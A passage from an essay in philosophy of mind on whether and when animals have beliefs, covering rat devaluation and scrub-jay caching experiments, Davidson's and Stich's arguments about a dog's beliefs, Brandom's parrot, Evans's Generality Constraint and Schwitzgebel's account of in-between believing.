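Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Lund, was more interested in whether an animal can represent something that is not there. His *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (1995) compares a snake with a cat. The snake strikes a mouse using sight or heat sensors, follows the wounded mouse by smell, and finds its head by touch in order to swallow it. If the mouse dies in full view, the snake still follows the scent trail to reach it. The snake uses at least three kinds of cue, but each controls a different stage of the hunt, so this is not robust tracking. A cat combines what it sees, hears and smells, expects a mouse that runs behind a curtain to come out on the other side, and waits outside a mouse hole even when it cannot sense a mouse.

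Gärdenfors calls a representation cued if it stands for something present, or if something in the recent situation triggered it. A cat that hears crunching in a closet and comes to believe there is a mouse inside has a cued representation, even if there is no mouse. A detached representation needs no such trigger. His example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips its leaves and returns to fish for termites with it. The chimpanzee must have represented the finished tool and its use before making the tool. Storing food is not always evidence of such foresight. According to Gärdenfors, a squirrel gathering nuts has no representation of winter, and if someone fills its store, it keeps gathering until the urge passes.

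Decoupling concerns whether a representation is tied to one use, while detachment in Gärdenfors's sense concerns whether an animal can have it when the object is absent. The sight of the fruit tree is decoupled in Papineau's sense but cued, because the tree is in view. If an animal could remember a hiding place for months but use the memory only to go and dig there, it would represent something absent, but the representation would have only one use. A representation is fully detached, in a sense that combines both ideas, if the animal can use it when the object is absent and for more than one response.

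Gärdenfors thinks detachment comes in degrees, with no sharp line between cued and detached representations. In *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, a paper with Ingar Brinck, he places both kinds at a first level of intentionality, so he doesn't treat detachment as the beginning of intentionality. Agents reach an intermediate level when their detached representations form a coherent inner world that they can use to consider what would happen if things were different.

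### Rats and a food that made them ill

A rat that presses a lever for food might press because it expects food. Or the food might have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat now presses without representing any result. The rat would behave the same way in either case as long as it still wanted the food. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two possibilities by devaluing the food after the rats had learned to press.

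Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let them eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets than others for which eating and illness had not been paired. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer delivered anything. Rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less.

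The test had to be run without pellets, because otherwise the rats could have learned during it that pressing now led to something nasty. Pressing had never been followed by illness, so a mere link between the lever and the movement should have been as strong as before. To press less, the rats had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they later learned about the pellets. Illness also does not simply make rats less active. Other experimenters gave thirsty rats several responses that produced differently flavoured drinks. When they paired one flavour with illness, the rats made fewer of the responses that had produced it, and when they paired a flavour with sucrose, the rats made more.

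Dickinson's explanation is close to an everyday one in terms of belief and desire. The rat represents that pressing brings pellets, and it no longer wants pellets. Sterelny accepts the results but thinks associations can explain them if rats have sufficiently specific drives. He distinguishes drives, such as thirst, from preferences, which represent some goal in the outside world. Spurrett explains that Sterelny thinks drives usually suffice because the inside of an animal is a transparent environment, where organs gain no advantage from sending one another misleading signals. Spurrett replies that the transparency of an animal's internal signals has limits.

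Papineau agrees that the rats needn't reason. But he points out that even the associative explanation requires them to register which outcome a response produces, and that this is enough for decoupling as he defines it. A rat that learned this way could respond to the same bell by pressing a lever when hungry and pulling a chain when thirsty, so its response would depend on what it wants.

The connection between hunger and the value of food is less direct than this example suggests. In one experiment, rats learned to press for an unfamiliar food when they were full. Hunger later made them press more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. The rats apparently had to discover that the food was worth having when they were hungry. This fits the idea that they represented the food and its value, but it also shows that a hungry rat does not automatically use everything it has learned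 about where food comes from.

Longer training can change the result. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less after the food lost its value if they had made about 100 rewarded presses, but not if they had made about 500. In the longer-trained rats, pressing had apparently become a habit. López, Soto and Bura (2016) describe this as a shift to control by the stimulus, though they also cite evidence against it. If the finding is right, two rats can press the same lever in the same way, but only one because of something like a belief that pressing brings pellets. It doesn't follow that the other rat has lost that belief, since a person who flips a switch out of habit during a power cut still knows what the switch is for.

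### Jays and hidden worms

In the rat's test, the food was absent but the lever was present, so by Gärdenfors's definition any representation of pellets was probably cued. Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, tested the jays' memory over several days. Scrub jays cache, or hide, food. They prefer wax worms to peanuts, but the worms rot.

Each jay hid peanuts in one side of a sand-filled tray and worms in the other, 120 hours apart, and searched the tray 4 hours after hiding the second food. By then the worms had been hidden for 4 hours if the jay had hidden them second, or 124 hours if it had hidden them first. Birds in one group had learned that worms were rotten after 124 hours. Each trial used a new, distinctive tray, so the birds could not simply learn to favour one place. In the tests the experimenters removed all the food and replaced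 the sand, so the birds could not search by sight or smell.

Four of the five birds in this group looked first on the worm side when the worms were 4 hours old, and all five looked first on the peanut side when the worms were 124 hours old. A second group always found fresh worms during training because the experimenters replaced the old ones, and every bird looked first on the worm side after either interval. The experiment started with 23 birds in three groups, but the analysis included only 17 because six failed to store both foods in the tests.

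The first alternative explanation is that the jays forgot where the worms were sooner than they forgot where the peanuts were. The second group's behavior is evidence against this, because those birds still preferred the worm side after 124 hours, though they searched there less than after 4 hours. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis nevertheless argued that a fading memory of the worms might explain the results. *Why might animals remember?* (2024) reports more direct evidence against this from a later experiment, in which jays learned to search for worms after a long interval but not after a short one. They couldn't have done this if they had forgotten where the worms were.

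The jays may also have judged how familiar the tray was rather than how long ago they had hidden each food. *Time in mind* (2026) describes a follow-up in which birds hid worms on one side of a tray 120 hours before or after they hid peanuts on the other. The birds could not have worked out which food was older from the familiarity of the tray as a whole.

A more sceptical explanation is that the birds did remember, but the memory was a kind of instruction, such as "go to the worm side unless it has been a long time". A 2003 experiment described in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) makes this less likely. Jays hid crickets and peanuts in a different tray on each of three days. In their earlier experience, crickets had stayed fresh for three days. On the fourth and fifth days they searched the first two trays and found that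 the crickets had rotted. On the sixth day they searched the third tray less for crickets than for peanuts, although they had learned nothing new about that tray.

When the jays hid the third batch of crickets, they did not yet have a reason to avoid it. They must have stored information that they could use differently once they learned that crickets rot sooner than they had expected. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) calls this flexibility, one of three criteria that researchers use for episodic-like memory. The bird must store what it hid, where and when, and combine these in a single representation, in a form that doesn't specify how it will use them. The last criterion is close to Sterelny's notion of decoupling, although in these experiments the jays used the information only to decide where to search.

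Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, addressed a remaining weakness of the original design. With only two places to search, a bird that avoids old worms will end up among the peanuts whether or not it remembers them. They added two trays that the birds had never been able to use. Only four of 11 birds completed both tests. After 4 hours, all four went first to the worms. After 76 hours, when the worms would have rotted, one went first to the pine nuts that had replaced the peanuts, one to the worms and two to the unused trays. During the first three minutes, however, the birds searched more in the trays they had used than in the others. Worsfold and colleagues take their results to support the earlier ones, but four birds are too few to show a reliable switch to the nuts.

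Brea and colleagues tested whether a jay needs anything like "mental time travel", the ability to relive the past or imagine the future. They built a simulated bird with hunger, a simple form of learning from reward, and a memory network that shifts each record from one layer to the next as time passes, so that a record's layer shows roughly how old it is. If the simulated bird finds a rotten cricket after three days, it becomes less likely to search for other crickets of that age. Without any mental time travel, the model accounted well for 28 published experiments with food-caching birds. When the simulations used as many birds as the original experiments, they reproduced about half of the most important statistical results, and with ten times as many birds they reproduced 85 to 90 per cent.

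This is a simpler explanation than mental time travel, but it still assumes that the bird represents hidden food. The model did much worse on the memory experiments without its memory network, which records what the bird hid, where and how long ago. *Episodic memory in animals?* (2025) argues that the "when" is crucial, because learned rules can explain how an animal remembers what is where. A rat, for example, can learn to press the left lever for water and the right one for food. The "when" matters for whether jays remember events as people do, but it matters less for whether they have beliefs, since a person can believe that her keys are in the drawer without remembering putting them there.

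By Gärdenfors's strict definition, even the jays may not have shown a detached representation. They were looking at the tray when they searched it, and in the model the sight of the tray brings back the memory. The experiments show that a jay can be guided by food it hid days ago and can no longer see or smell, but not that it thinks about the food without a reminder.

### Where belief might begin

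Sterelny and Gärdenfors give us three things to look for in a believer: it uses several cues to track the same thing, uses the same internal state for several purposes, and can represent something absent. Each comes in degrees, since an animal can use two cues or ten, put a state to two uses or a hundred, and remember food for an hour or a winter.

People who apply the same criterion can also get very different answers. According to Papineau, Sterelny suspects that decoupled representations may have appeared only when great apes began to keep track of one another's minds. Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that, properly understood, they are everywhere among multicellular animals, and that Sterelny's definition therefore does not pick out anything like belief. Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny's account against this criticism,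 but agrees that it explains little about how simple control develops into complex control. Part of the trouble is that there is no obvious way to count an animal's responses, a problem Bennett also had with counting mechanisms.

Papineau's version offers the best prospect of a threshold. There is a real difference between a state that serves only one motive and one that can also serve a second, because the latter carries information without settling what to do about it. But the threshold would be low. A controller in an office building might use the same temperature readings to run the boiler, open the vents and keep the pipes from freezing. It might have several sensors and use last month's readings to set when heating starts. If design can give its settings functions, it has all three features. Dennett could say that it has some simple beliefs, since it is close to his enriched thermostat.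 Anyone who disagrees will have to require something more, such as the ability to infer one belief from another.

None of the three features is enough for belief by itself. The reed warbler uses many cues, but they may produce only an urge to get rid of an egg. A diary can preserve information about absent things for centuries without using it. And a state may have several uses only in the way that a switch wired to several devices does.

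Not every belief needs all three features, either. Someone can believe that there is a fire solely because she hears an alarm. A man with amnesia who forgets everything within a minute can believe that there is a cup in front of him. It is much harder to describe a belief that could lead to only one action, whatever the believer wanted. If a man could use the information that the cup is there only to pick it up, and never to avoid knocking it over or to tell a thirsty friend where it was, we would probably say that he had a reflex. Availability for different purposes therefore seems the closest of the three to a requirement for belief.

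The three features also vary independently, which complicates a graded account. The jay keeps information about hidden food for days, but these experiments show it using that information only to search. The rat uses its knowledge of the lever differently when its wants change, but the lever is in front of it when it acts. If nothing determines how to weigh a longer memory against a wider range of uses, there may be no answer to which animal is closer to having beliefs, even if both are closer than the ant.

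## The dog under the tree: concepts and inference as the threshold

Norman Malcolm told a story about a dog to show that dogs think. The dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. Malcolm expected anyone watching from a window to say "He thinks that the cat went up that oak tree". Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), uses the same story to argue that the dog has neither this belief nor any other.

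Davidson agrees that animals without language can tell colours and shapes apart, learn from experience, and respond to new things as they have learned to respond to similar ones. He thinks none of this amounts to belief, so the rats that pressed less for pellets and the jays that avoided old worms would probably not have changed his mind. He claims that a creature without a language has no thoughts at all, but not that people think in words or that every thought needs a sentence to express it.

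### The oldest tree in sight

The oak is also the oldest tree in view, and Davidson asks whether the dog believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree in view. A person watching could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, because she might not know how old the oak is. Replacing one description of a thing with another can therefore turn a true belief ascription into a false one. Philosophers call this feature opacity, and Davidson treats it as a mark of talk about beliefs. He finds it hard even to make sense of the question about the dog.

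Davidson argues that the dog must pick out the tree in some way, even if we mean only that there is a certain tree the dog thinks the cat went up, and leave open how the dog thinks of it. The dog could hardly think of it as a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. Davidson gives no fixed list, but if the dog had none of these beliefs, we would have no reason to say that its belief was about a tree.

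His first argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What makes a belief the belief it is, and gives it its content, is partly its place in a network of other beliefs.
2. A creature therefore has a particular belief only if it has many related ones.
3. A creature has such a network only if its actual and potential behaviour forms a pattern complex enough to show what the network contains.
4. Without language, a dog's behaviour forms no such pattern.
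5. So the dog doesn't believe that the cat went up the oak, and we could say the same of any other belief.

Davidson concedes that these considerations fall short of a proof. They suggest, he says, only that "there probably can't be much thought without language".

The claim about networks is plausible for people. If someone said that the cat was up the oak but denied that oaks were plants, that cats were animals and that either could be touched, we would wonder what she was talking about. But a small network might be enough for a modest belief. Perhaps the dog believes that the thing it was chasing went up this tall hard thing, that such creatures run away, and that it can't climb after them. Those beliefs would support one another even if the dog knew nothing about plants. The word "oak" would misdescribe what the dog believes, but the dog might still believe something false.

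We might also describe what the dog believes without finding a sentence that matches its thought. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001) recommends theories that don't treat content as linguistic, including Robert Stalnaker's. On Stalnaker's theory, the content of a belief is the set of possible situations in which the belief would be true. The dog's belief would then be true in every situation in which the cat is up there, whatever the age or species of the tree. Davidson could ask why this is the right set, rather than the set of situations in which the smell of cat comes from up there. Experiments could separate some of these possibilities, for example by letting the dog see the cat in one place and smell it in another. They probably wouldn't eliminate every alternative, but the same difficulty arose with the frog and the fly, and it doesn't show that the dog's state has no content.

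The claim that only speech makes behaviour complex enough is the weakest part of the argument. Davidson himself works out what someone believes by assuming that she is largely rational and looking for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of what she does. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), points out that Davidson would not refuse to ascribe beliefs to a silent person, and that animals also do a great deal that we can interpret in this way. Even if speech is the best evidence of belief, it need not be the only evidence. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease, but some people with the disease have no rash.

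Davidson knew that people successfully explain what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. He compares this to an observer who doesn't know how a heat-seeking missile works, and who supposes that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that turning left will help. The observer may be justified, but he is wrong, since the beliefs and desires that explain the missile's movement belong to the people who built it. The example shows that a useful explanation can be false, but not that the explanation of the dog is false. Davidson notes that many animals behave far more like people than missiles do, and that we often have no better way to explain what they do.

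### What Fido believes about the bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, accepts much of what Davidson says about networks but draws a different conclusion. In Stich's example, a dog named Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard, then goes out and digs there. Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the collar bone of a blue whale. He couldn't tell a real bone from a plastic one coated in flavoured soy protein, and we could not explain the difference to him. Stich says we would not ascribe any belief about bones to a human being who was this hopelessly ignorant.

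The philosopher David Armstrong thought this was only a gap in our knowledge. He held that the dog has its own concepts, and that animal psychologists might find out exactly what they are after generations of work. Stich asks us to suppose that they succeed and produce a long list of shapes, textures and molecules. Fido recognises a thing in the way he recognises bones if and only if it has the properties on the list. Now Fido sees a bone and tenses with anticipation. "He believes there is a bone in front of him" still credits him with too much. "He believes there is an object with this shape and these molecules in front of him" is worse, since it credits him with knowledge of geometry and organic chemistry.

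Stich concludes that we can say what someone believes about a subject only if she shares a large part of our network of beliefs about it. Davidson's view differs slightly in requiring the background beliefs to be mostly true. Stich thinks agreement matters more than truth, because we would have the same trouble saying what a creature believed if it lacked most of our beliefs, even if it believed nothing false.

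It doesn't follow that Fido believes nothing. According to Stich, we ordinarily expect a belief to have two features. It has a causal role, arising from perception and inference and combining with desires to cause behaviour. It also has a content that we can state. In the people around us the two features go together, so we never have to decide which matters more. Fido's state seems to have the role but no content that we can state.

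We face a problem whether or not we call Fido's state a belief. If every belief must have a content that we can state, then a scientist in the distant future who teaches a theory radically unlike any of ours isn't expressing beliefs. Whether a creature has beliefs would also depend on how much its states resemble our beliefs, and that resemblance doesn't explain its behavior. But if we call Fido's state a belief even though we can't state its content, Stich thinks we can't readily say when it is true or false. It is then much harder to judge whether Fido is rational, since good inferences are largely those that lead from truths to truths.

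Stich thinks that neither the ordinary concept of belief nor further knowledge about dogs will settle whether dogs have beliefs. He ends with a paraphrase of his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." His argument is about an unsettled word, though this conclusion sounds like a graded account. Fido has one of two features that usually go together, and the meaning of "belief" doesn't determine whether one is enough. He is therefore a borderline case, but showing that "Fido believes there is a bone in the yard" is half true would take a further argument. The section "People who partly believe" covers Stich's case of Mrs T, whose failing memory raises a similar problem about a human being.

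Stich may also give up on truth too quickly. Suppose the neighbour dug up the bone during the night. Fido runs to the spot, digs, finds nothing and looks elsewhere. We can say that he was wrong about what was there, and describe what would have made him right, without a sentence that expresses his view of it. His belief could have truth conditions even though no English that-clause fits it exactly. This would not resolve every difficulty about content, but it makes counting Fido as a believer less problematic than Stich supposed.

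This dispute has therefore persisted more because people disagree about what belief is than because they know too little about dogs, as Starzak and Newen also observe in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*. A representationalist could look for a stored state with the right structure, while someone who thinks beliefs must fit a that-clause would deny that the dog has beliefs, whatever anyone found in its brain.

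### A missing coin

Davidson relies more heavily on a second argument, which doesn't depend on how many beliefs a dog has. Someone believes there is a coin in her pocket and is surprised when she empties the pocket and finds none. A loud noise could startle her even if she had no beliefs about it, but to be surprised in Davidson's sense she must notice a contrast between what she believed and what she believes now. She comes to believe that her earlier belief was false.

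The argument has these steps:

1. A creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise about whether some of them are correct.
2. Such surprise involves a belief about a belief.
3. So a creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief, and with it the idea of an objective truth that doesn't depend on what anyone believes.
4. Only a creature with language can have that concept.
5. So only a creature with language has beliefs.

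Davidson requires a believer to have the concept of belief and to apply it sometimes, but not to be aware of every belief she has. She can believe that the coin is in her pocket without giving it a thought.

When Fido finds no bone, he could stop, sniff and start digging a metre away. To explain this, we seem to need a state that represents the bone as being here and a later state that represents it as not being here, but neither has to be about the other. Davidson could say that Fido has only changed his response, or perhaps his mind, without being surprised. That would protect the claim that surprise requires a belief about a belief, but it would leave unclear why every believer must be capable of surprise and not just of changing its mind. Davidson holds that no one could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprise about their correctness, but he gives little argument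 for this.

*Animal Belief* (2000) also finds Davidson's argument inadequate, but reaches the same conclusion in a different way. According to this paper, a believer must be able to distinguish true beliefs from false ones, and a change in its beliefs from a change in the world. When the bone is missing, either someone took it or it was never there. A person can wonder which, and the paper argues that she needs language to think about what would have been so. Perhaps Fido can't wonder about this. But a creature that searched in the right places in both cases would have corrected itself about the bone, and it seems possible to do that without being able to ask why a correction was necessary.

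Davidson knew of a harder case for the claim about language. Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and has no language. Arthur heats a strange metal in his fire and tries to hammer it, but it stays as hard as before. He tries again, paces, and sits staring ahead for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, piles on wood, heats the metal again and hammers it successfully. Weiss thought this was strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that if Arthur was surprised, he had reflective thoughts, but objects that Weiss's description assumes what it should prove. Yet if language is necessary for surprise, Arthur was not surprised, and nothing he could have done at the fire would have counted as evidence that he was.

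### Two creatures and a shared world

Davidson offers an analogy, rather than a proof, to support his claim that the idea of objective truth requires language. If he were bolted to the ground, he could tell an object's direction but not its distance. If he could move, he could work out the distance by sighting the object from two places and using the distance between them as a base line. Similarly, he thinks, a creature gets the idea of how things really are only by comparing its responses with another creature's, a process he calls triangulation. Each creature responds to the same object and to the other creature, and language is the base line between them.

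The comparison gives each creature a way to be wrong, since one may come to expect a lion whenever it sees another react in a certain way, and sometimes no lion appears. It is also meant to explain why a thought is about the lion rather than the light reaching the eye, because the lion is where the causes of the two creatures' responses meet. Simple triangulation doesn't require thought. Davidson describes monkeys that give different warning sounds for snakes, eagles and lions, and hide, run or climb accordingly, but he denies that they have beliefs. He thinks two creatures have the idea of truth only when they can exchange propositions.

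He admits that he doesn't know how to show that there is no other way to get this idea, and he puts the word "argument" in quotation marks. Roskies adds, in the section *Davidson's Master Argument*, that nothing in triangulation requires the participants to have a robust concept of belief rather than a weaker one.

This matters because "the concept of belief" can mean several things. Psychologists often credit a child with the concept when she understands that another person believes something false. Many three-year-olds who talk fluently fail the standard tests of this, and it would be odd to conclude that they believe nothing. If Davidson means only some grasp that the world is independent of how it seems, believers may well need it, but it is much less clear that this grasp depends on language. Roskies also considers an intermediate ability to attribute mental states. She argues that if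 "the concept of belief" keeps one meaning throughout, at least one premise is false, and that if its meaning shifts so that every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Burge makes a deeper objection in *Origins of Objectivity*. He argues that Davidson, like several other philosophers, over-intellectualises representation by requiring a creature to represent the conditions that make its representations objective. Something must make the dog right or wrong about the cat, but the dog doesn't have to think about what that is, just as people can speak grammatically without having the concept of grammar. For Burge, perceptual constancies already allow a single animal to see an object and not just register the light from it, so the animal doesn't need a companion to settle what it is looking at.

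The objection succeeds against the demand for a concept of belief, but it doesn't show that the dog has beliefs, which according to Burge require the ability to make propositional inferences. Davidson never denied that the dog could respond to the cat. The remaining dispute is over whether a creature could reason from one thing to another without having the idea that it might be mistaken. Pompe-Alama, in *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, suggests that philosophers overrate language because of how we experience our own thinking. This may explain why the demand for language seems natural, but the demand could still be right.

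### The parrot that says "red"

Robert Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, sets the threshold at inference. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, he imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is as reliable as a person who reports the colour of a ball. A thermostat is also reliable, and so in a sense is a lump of iron, which sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting in one and not in the other. Brandom asks what the person can do that the parrot, the thermostat and the iron can't.

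His answer is that the person knows, at least in practice, what implies that a thing is red and what its being red implies. She will not call the ball green as well. If she is told that it is scarlet, she can conclude that it is red and therefore coloured. The parrot makes none of these connections. Sellars called such steps material inferences, because they depend on the content of the words rather than on logical form. Another is the step from "lightning is seen now" to "thunder will be heard soon", which a person can make without having studied logic or having any general theory of storms.

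On this view, nobody can have only one concept. Grasping "red" means mastering at least some of its connections with other concepts, so even simply reporting what one sees depends on being able to do more than report. In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, Brandom distinguishes between the reliable responses of thermostats and land mines, sentience, which he describes as being awake and which cats share with us, and sapience, which is understanding.

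The parrot example gives us good reason to require something beyond reliability, but it is less clear what. Sellars and Brandom require that a state serve as both a premise and a conclusion in inferences, and that it belong to a practice of making claims and giving and asking for reasons. The parrot meets neither requirement, so the example doesn't show whether both are necessary. Stich's Fido might meet the first alone. If he believes that scratching at the door will make his master open it, and that an open door will let him reach a bone, he can conclude that scratching will get him the bone. But he can't give this as his reason or defend it to anyone. Brandom would say that Fido therefore has no concepts, but someone who accepted only the first requirement could allow that he has a few.

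Brandom's phrase "at least some" also leaves the number open. A trainer could teach the parrot to say "coloured" after "red", and to squawk when someone points to a red ball and says "green". At first these would just be two more tricks. If the parrot then used new colour words correctly in combinations nobody had taught it, the trainer would find it harder to say that it was only responding. But no single new combination would obviously turn the tricks into inferences.

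### Putting old thoughts together in new ways

Gareth Evans described a different condition, the Generality Constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that a is F and that b is G, she must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. A person who can think that the cat is up the tree and that the postman is at the door can also think that the postman is up the tree, however unlikely that is. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, presumably including the thought that the cat is a prime number.

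Evans explains the constraint by treating a thought as the joint exercise of two abilities, one for thinking of a particular thing and one for thinking of what it is for something to have a given property. If a thinker uses the same ability to think of the cat in several thoughts, she should be able to combine that ability with her understanding of any suitable property. McCarthy's thermostat fails the constraint because its state for "the room is too cold" has no parts to recombine.

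The constraint doesn't mention language, so a dog could in principle meet it. Suppose a dog keeps track of its owner, a cat and a ball, and each can be up the tree, at the door or under the sofa. Three subjects and three predicates give nine possible thoughts. If the dog had only looked for the cat up the tree and its owner at the door, it might still look up when its owner climbed a ladder into the branches. That would be some evidence that it could recombine what it knows. If it looked up only for cats, even after seeing other things go up the tree, we would have reason to think it had a single state for cats in trees, with no separate parts.

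A dog might manage six of the nine combinations. On a strict reading, it then fails the constraint and has no thoughts of this kind. On a weaker reading, in which a thinker has to be able to recombine only some of its concepts with some others, it passes. The strict reading explains why the parts of a thought count as parts, but it is demanding. The weaker reading may be too easy to satisfy. A map with movable markers can show any object in any place, but on Burge's account animals' inner maps contain no propositions. If he is right, a creature could recombine objects and places freely without being able to think that the cat is not up the tree.

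### Between no thought and thought

Networks, inferences and recombination can therefore all be partial, even though philosophers usually present them as thresholds. The argument that nobody can have just one belief doesn't rule out a creature with twenty. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* takes this sort of intermediate position. According to the paper, Davidson's argument about the concept of belief is unconvincing, but his points about opacity, concepts and networks help to show how far thought depends on language. The paper concludes that none of this rules out simple thoughts in animals.

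In "The Emergence of Thought" (1999), Davidson explains why he finds it difficult to describe a gradual beginning of thought. Beliefs depend on other beliefs and on desires, desires depend on beliefs, and intentions depend on both, so in his view they can't appear one after another. Yet both in evolution and in the life of a child there is a time without thought and a later time with it. We can describe a child saying her first words in terms of nerves, movements and sounds, or as someone who thinks and means things. Davidson thinks the second description claims too much. A mouse with suitable vocal cords could learn to say "cheese" without meaning anything by it, and children at first utter words in much the same way. But he recognises that the first description is inadequate too: "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between".

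Davidson suspects that the difficulty of describing "half-formed minds" may be more than a shortage of words, and that describing them may even be impossible. He concedes to graded accounts that minds can be half-formed, but not that such minds have beliefs to some degree. He thinks the words "belief" and "desire" apply clearly only once the whole pattern is in place.

A lecture page called *Davidson's Challenge* treats the remark as a reason to develop new concepts, since both common sense and scientific theories generally take adults as their model. Some such concepts now exist, including Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, Sterelny's decoupled representations and Burge's maps without propositions. These states are more than mere reactions and may be less than beliefs. The concepts refer to particular abilities that a creature can lack or have to some extent, so we can use them to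 describe the dog under the oak in detail without first deciding whether it believes anything.

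## People who partly believe

Davidson could not find a way to describe what lies between having no thoughts and having them. It can be similarly hard to describe someone who plainly has a mind but is losing a particular belief, or holds it only in some respects.

Stich tells the story of Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. He admits in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983) that he idealised her history somewhat. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and in her sixties she often described it and explained its effects on the politics of the day. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, though she seemed to reason as well as ever. At first she forgot recent things, such as where she had left her knitting. Later she could not say how the Senate differed from the House, what a president did,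 or who George Washington was. A few weeks before her death, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she said he had been assassinated. But she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was, and she could not say whether she had died herself.

Nearly everyone Stich asked said that by then she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. She had certainly believed it once, but no single loss seems to have ended the belief. Forgetting the length of a president's term did not affect the belief, though forgetting what death is surely did. Suppose that at some point she had forgotten what a president was but still knew that someone had killed McKinley. We could say that she partly believed that he was assassinated, or that she fully believed something simpler, that a man called McKinley was killed. The second description no longer works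 once she starts to lose her understanding of death, because there is then no simpler belief that she clearly has.

Stich uses the case against the theory that a belief is a stored sentence with certain causal powers. If the disease erased only her other sentences, her sentence about McKinley kept its causal powers, because it would interact with the others as before if they were restored. On that theory, she believed it to the end. Stich concludes that the surrounding beliefs matter here, as they did with Fido. Stich's eight-year-old son was going through the reverse process. He could assert that E = mc², but he would come to share a physicist's belief only by learning much more science.

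### A profile, item by item

In *In-Between Believing* (2001), Schwitzgebel says that a person is in an in-between state of belief when it is not quite accurate to say either that she believes something or that she doesn't. His memory of his roommate's friend's surname went through such a state as it faded. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) explains these states in terms of dispositions, such as salt's disposition to dissolve when put in water. On this account, a person believes something if she has enough of the dispositions to act, feel and think that we associate with that belief.

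Schwitzgebel's example is Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge. Several of the dispositions concern what Joe does. He will say there is beer in the fridge if someone asks, go to the fridge if he wants a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest. Others concern conscious experience. He may say to himself that there is beer in the fridge, and if he opened the door and found none, he would feel surprised as well as look surprised. He is also disposed to infer, for example, that the fridge is not empty and that there is beer in the house. Nobody could complete the list, and no single item on it is necessary or sufficient.

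Suppose Joe has filled the fridge with Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a kind of beer. Schwitzgebel mentions this case without working through the profile, so we will do that here. Joe would presumably deny that he had any beer, and would go to the shop if he wanted one. He would go to the fridge if he wanted a Budweiser, and would offer one to a guest who asked for it by name. An empty fridge would surprise him. He would conclude that there was something to drink in the house, but not that there was beer. Someone who knew all this would know everything relevant about Joe's state of mind, and would still hesitate to say whether he believed there was beer in the fridge.

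A missing disposition doesn't always count against a belief. If Joe keeps quiet about his beer when guests arrive because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb, we can't infer from his silence what he believes. Schwitzgebel calls such circumstances excusing conditions. Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, describes a man who skates warily on thin ice but doesn't warn others because he would enjoy seeing them fall through. He has only some of the usual dispositions, yet he fully believes that the ice is thin. Schwitzgebel can answer that malice excuses his silence. That answer depends on knowing something about the man's desires, which would be a serious problem for anyone trying to define belief without mentioning other mental states, but Schwitzgebel isn't trying to do that.

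He does claim that once we have described all of a person's dispositions, there is no further fact about what the person really believes. He compares such a person to a computer that is stable except when it has just printed something. We might call it stable when lending it to a child who wants to play games, and unstable when lending it to a student who needs to print a dissertation. It would be odd to ask whether, underneath, it is really stable. Similarly, a student called Ellen sincerely says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but correctly uses "anarquista" as masculine for a male anarchist. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but saying so would be misleading if we want to know whether she will make mistakes in conversation.

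The comparison with the computer is persuasive only if belief is like the computer's stability. If belief is more like having a virus, a full description of someone's behavior could leave open whether they have the belief.

### Stored, divided or changing beliefs

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) treat belief as a stored representation. They accept that a person always either has the representation or lacks it, but think access to it comes in degrees. As Schwitzgebel forgot the surname, fewer cues may have brought it back, and recalling it may have taken more effort, while the representation remained stored. They think further tests could distinguish a name he could no longer retrieve from one he no longer stored.

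Their proposal has the advantage of suggesting experiments. For example, someone who believes there are eight planets may or may not also have a stored belief that there are fewer than 127. If she has to infer it, she should take longer to agree to it than to the statement that there are eight. But such an experiment tests whether she has stored a representation, and the dispute is over whether storing one amounts to believing it. According to Schwitzgebel, Mandelbaum holds that if someone tells you that dogs are made of paper, you believe it even after rejecting it as absurd, because your mind has stored the representation and it has begun to influence your thinking. Most people would rather say you never believed it. Mrs T may also have had a stored representation that did not amount to a belief.

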